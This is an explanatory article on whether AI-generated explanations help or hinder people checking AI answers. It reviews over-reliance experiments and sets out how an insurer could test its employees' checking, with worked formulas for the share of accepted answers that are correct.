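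The insurer still needs to check that the system is working. If the insurer re-examines 300 randomly chosen payments and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of its automatic payments in that period were wrong. When the software or the mix of claims changes, the insurer needs a new sample.

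## Testing whether people can check with the explanation they are given

An explanation can contain everything needed to check an answer and still make people worse at checking it. Suppose an insurer has an employee re-examine 300 payments to learn how reliable its system is. This works only if she notices the bad payments. If she sees the system's explanation beside each payment and finds it persuasive, she may approve bad payments she would otherwise have questioned, and the insurer will then overestimate the system's reliability.

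*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by giving people some wrong answers and counting how many they accept. Fok and Weld object that this can count sensible behaviour as a mistake. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the system 99.999 per cent, an unsure person should follow the system, yet doing so counts as over-reliance whenever the system is wrong. They prefer to measure whether people relied on themselves or the system according to which was more likely to be right. That is fair for judging a person, but a test of an explanation still has to count the accepted errors, because the purpose of checking is to catch them.

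### Fok and Weld's review

In their 2023 review, Fok and Weld list 29 results from 25 papers in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanation. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation let people verify the answer, and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Gain | No gain | Unclear |
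|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 24 | 0 | 21 | 3 |

The five successes involved solving mazes, answering trivia or Wikipedia questions, and answering multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Many of the other 24 involved predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and most of their explanations showed which details had influenced the AI. In the three unclear cases, people with the AI beat both, but they also did so when they saw only its answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

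The pattern is striking, but it doesn't prove that verifiable explanations caused the gains. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they had a theory to support. The tasks also differed, so something about them other than the explanations could account for the gains. For example, a maze has a definite answer that anyone can confirm immediately, whereas nobody can confirm from a defendant's file what he will do next year.

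Complementary performance is also a limited measure of success. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it ignores the size of the gain and the effort needed, and that a person and an AI can beat their separate scores while still doing badly. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI labels images correctly only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let people recognise every correct label. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone would reach 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent, and someone who is right 50 per cent of the time would reach 55 per cent. Both count as successes, but two extra points may not be worth the time spent reading explanations that are nearly always for wrong answers.

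### When checking is easier than solving

An experiment can avoid the problem of differing tasks by changing only the explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) did this in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent people scored alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, the path it gave as an explanation went through a wall.

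Half the participants in the first study saw only the suggested exit, and the others also saw the path in red. On mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the path made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. On mazes of 50 × 50 squares, where a drawn path saves much more effort, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall.

In the second study, another group got the path in words, such as "left, up, right, up". On the medium and large mazes, this group accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the red line, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The comparison between the words and the line is the most informative, because both describe the same route and differ mainly in how hard they are to check.

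Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors very obvious by turning the line blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but with so few people, the true rate could still be well above zero.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last study, people could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the red line than for the written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right.

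This older experiment used a simulated AI and guaranteed that every wrong explanation contained a visible fault, but wrong explanations from real systems often don't. The team had also tried similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but ended them early because the effect didn't appear large. They suspect the task was too easy, since many participants skimmed the passage for the answer.

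In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern for explanations that show which features influenced a prediction. These explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two results are compatible because people can check a path through a maze without knowing the right exit, but they may need to know roughly what the right answer is to see that an AI has relied on the wrong features. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

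### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

Prose explanations can make people quicker without making them better at finding errors. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true or false. Each person judged 20 claims from a set of 200 that other people had written to be hard to judge. Half of the 200 were false. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, received ten Wikipedia passages for each claim and gave a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims.

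Si and colleagues divided the workers into five groups of 16 and gave each group a different kind of material to read with the claims. The table shows how often each group judged the claims correctly.

| Material shown with the claim | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
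| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| The passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people with the explanation were right 74 per cent of the time and took 1.0 minute per claim, while people with the passages were right 73 per cent of the time and took 2.5 minutes. A company that looked only at these averages would choose the explanation and miss that people who had it accepted 65 per cent of the wrong verdicts, doing worse on those claims than people with no help. They would also have scored slightly better overall by accepting every verdict, since ChatGPT was right 78 per cent of the time.

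People who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected as false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

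Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also made people less accurate when ChatGPT's original verdict was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. Some readers believed the supporting argument, which only repeated the claim, even though the opposing argument included his correct rank, fifth. People shown the passages alongside the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim and did not do significantly better than people shown the passages alone, but with 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

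### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with a newer model. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both. GPT-4o generated the explanations in the summer of 2024.

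| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often preferred the wrong answers because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the percentages themselves. Explanations led people to accept more of both right and wrong answers. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

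The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is better than those many AI systems provide, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time and accepted the wrong one in the other 63 per cent of cases. Those who had sources but didn't open them gave the right answer 24.2 per cent of the time. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

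Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers here. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones.

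GPT-4o is also old by late-2026 standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if they also contradict themselves less often, readers will lose one of the main clues to the mistakes that remain. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

They also tested online workers rather than specialists. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares kinds of supporting information for judging AI answers, also recruited from the general public. It suggests that professional data curators might be less likely to accept a language model's explanations, because they care more about data quality and know how the source texts are organised. That is plausible, but an organisation whose checkers are doctors or lawyers should test whether it holds for them.

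### How to run a test

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its employees can check the system's decisions using its explanations. The insurer first needs past claims for which it has established the correct decision without the system. It then runs the system on these claims and keeps both the right and wrong decisions, along with their explanations. The system's own mistakes are the best test material, because errors that a person makes up may be easier to spot.

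If the system makes too few mistakes for the test, the insurer can plant some. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted plausible errors in a model's responses. The errors imitated invented facts, outdated knowledge and the effects of instructions hidden in a text. The insurer's planted errors also need persuasive explanations. Kim and colleagues got theirs by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

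Each employee then checks some claims with the decision alone and others with the decision and its explanation. No employee should see the same claim twice, and the version each employee sees should be chosen at random. Practical problems can disrupt random assignment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 66 of the 141 people whose adviser was a language model had been meant to have a human adviser, but no partner turned up within three minutes. People who arrive when few others are online may differ from the rest. Adding a group that works without the system would show whether the system helps at all.

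The employees should have the same time, tools and incentives as in their normal work. Kim and colleagues, for example, asked participants not to search the web, so their results may not apply to people who can search it while checking. The employees can be told that they are taking part in a test, but they should not be told which decisions are wrong or how many.

The insurer should record what the employees decide and how long they take, rather than rely on their opinions of the explanations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation for a wrong answer raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. For longer answers, the testers also have to decide in advance what counts as wrong, because a language model's output can be partly correct (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). One solution is to split the answer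 into separate statements and have people accept or reject each one.

### Working out the result

The test should measure, for each version, the share of wrong answers that checkers catch and the share of right answers they reject.

Suppose the system is right 80 per cent of the time, so 800 of every 1,000 answers are right and 200 are wrong. Checkers who see only the answer reject 5 per cent of the right ones and catch 70 per cent of the wrong ones. They accept 760 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 92.7 per cent of the answers they accept are right (760 ÷ 820). If a persuasive explanation leads them to catch only 20 per cent of the wrong answers, they accept 160 wrong ones, and the figure falls to 82.6 per cent (760 ÷ 920).

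| | Answer alone | With a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 760 | 760 |
| Right answers rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers caught | 140 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 160 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 92.7% | 82.6% |

The checkers make the right decision on 760 + 40 = 800 answers with the explanation, compared with 900 without it. Accepting all 1,000 answers without reading them would also give 800 right decisions, because with the explanation the checkers reject as many right answers as wrong ones.

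In general, if the system is right with probability *p*, and checkers reject a share *r* of right answers and catch a share *c* of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

The insurer should use the system's real accuracy for *p*, not the proportion of right answers in the test, which may contain extra errors. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, 98.4 per cent of the answers the same checkers accept are correct without the explanation, and 95.8 per cent with it. The difference is smaller, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong still rises from 1.6 to 4.2 per cent. The real *r* and *c* may also differ from those in the test, since people may be more alert when half the answers are wrong than when one in twenty is.

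Applying this formula to Kim and colleagues' acceptance rates, if a system is right 80 per cent of the time, between 77 and 81 per cent of the answers people accept would be correct, depending on what they saw with each answer. Accepting every answer would give 80 per cent, so their checks would hardly have helped, though the questions were unusually misleading.

A small test can detect only a large effect. If checkers catch 70 of 100 wrong answers, the true rate could easily be 9 points higher or lower. A drop from 70 to 20 per cent would still be obvious, but the insurer would need about 350 judgments of wrong answers for each version to reliably detect a drop from 70 to 60. It should spread these over many employees, because one careless person could otherwise make many of the mistakes.

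If the explanation makes checking worse, the insurer can change it and test again. It could put sources above the explanation, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or mark the figures that an employee can compare with the claim form. It could also leave out part of the explanation so that people have to think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two studies, one with 264 people who looked for shortest paths in a network and one with 210 who corrected spelling and grammar.

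Methods that make people think harder can also lead them to reject good answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such methods, including making people wait before they saw the explanation, made them less likely to accept predictions, whether right or wrong. If the insurer's employees catch 80 per cent of the wrong answers with a new version instead of 70, but reject 15 per cent of the right ones instead of 5, they will catch 20 more errors in every 1,000 decisions and reject 80 more correct answers.
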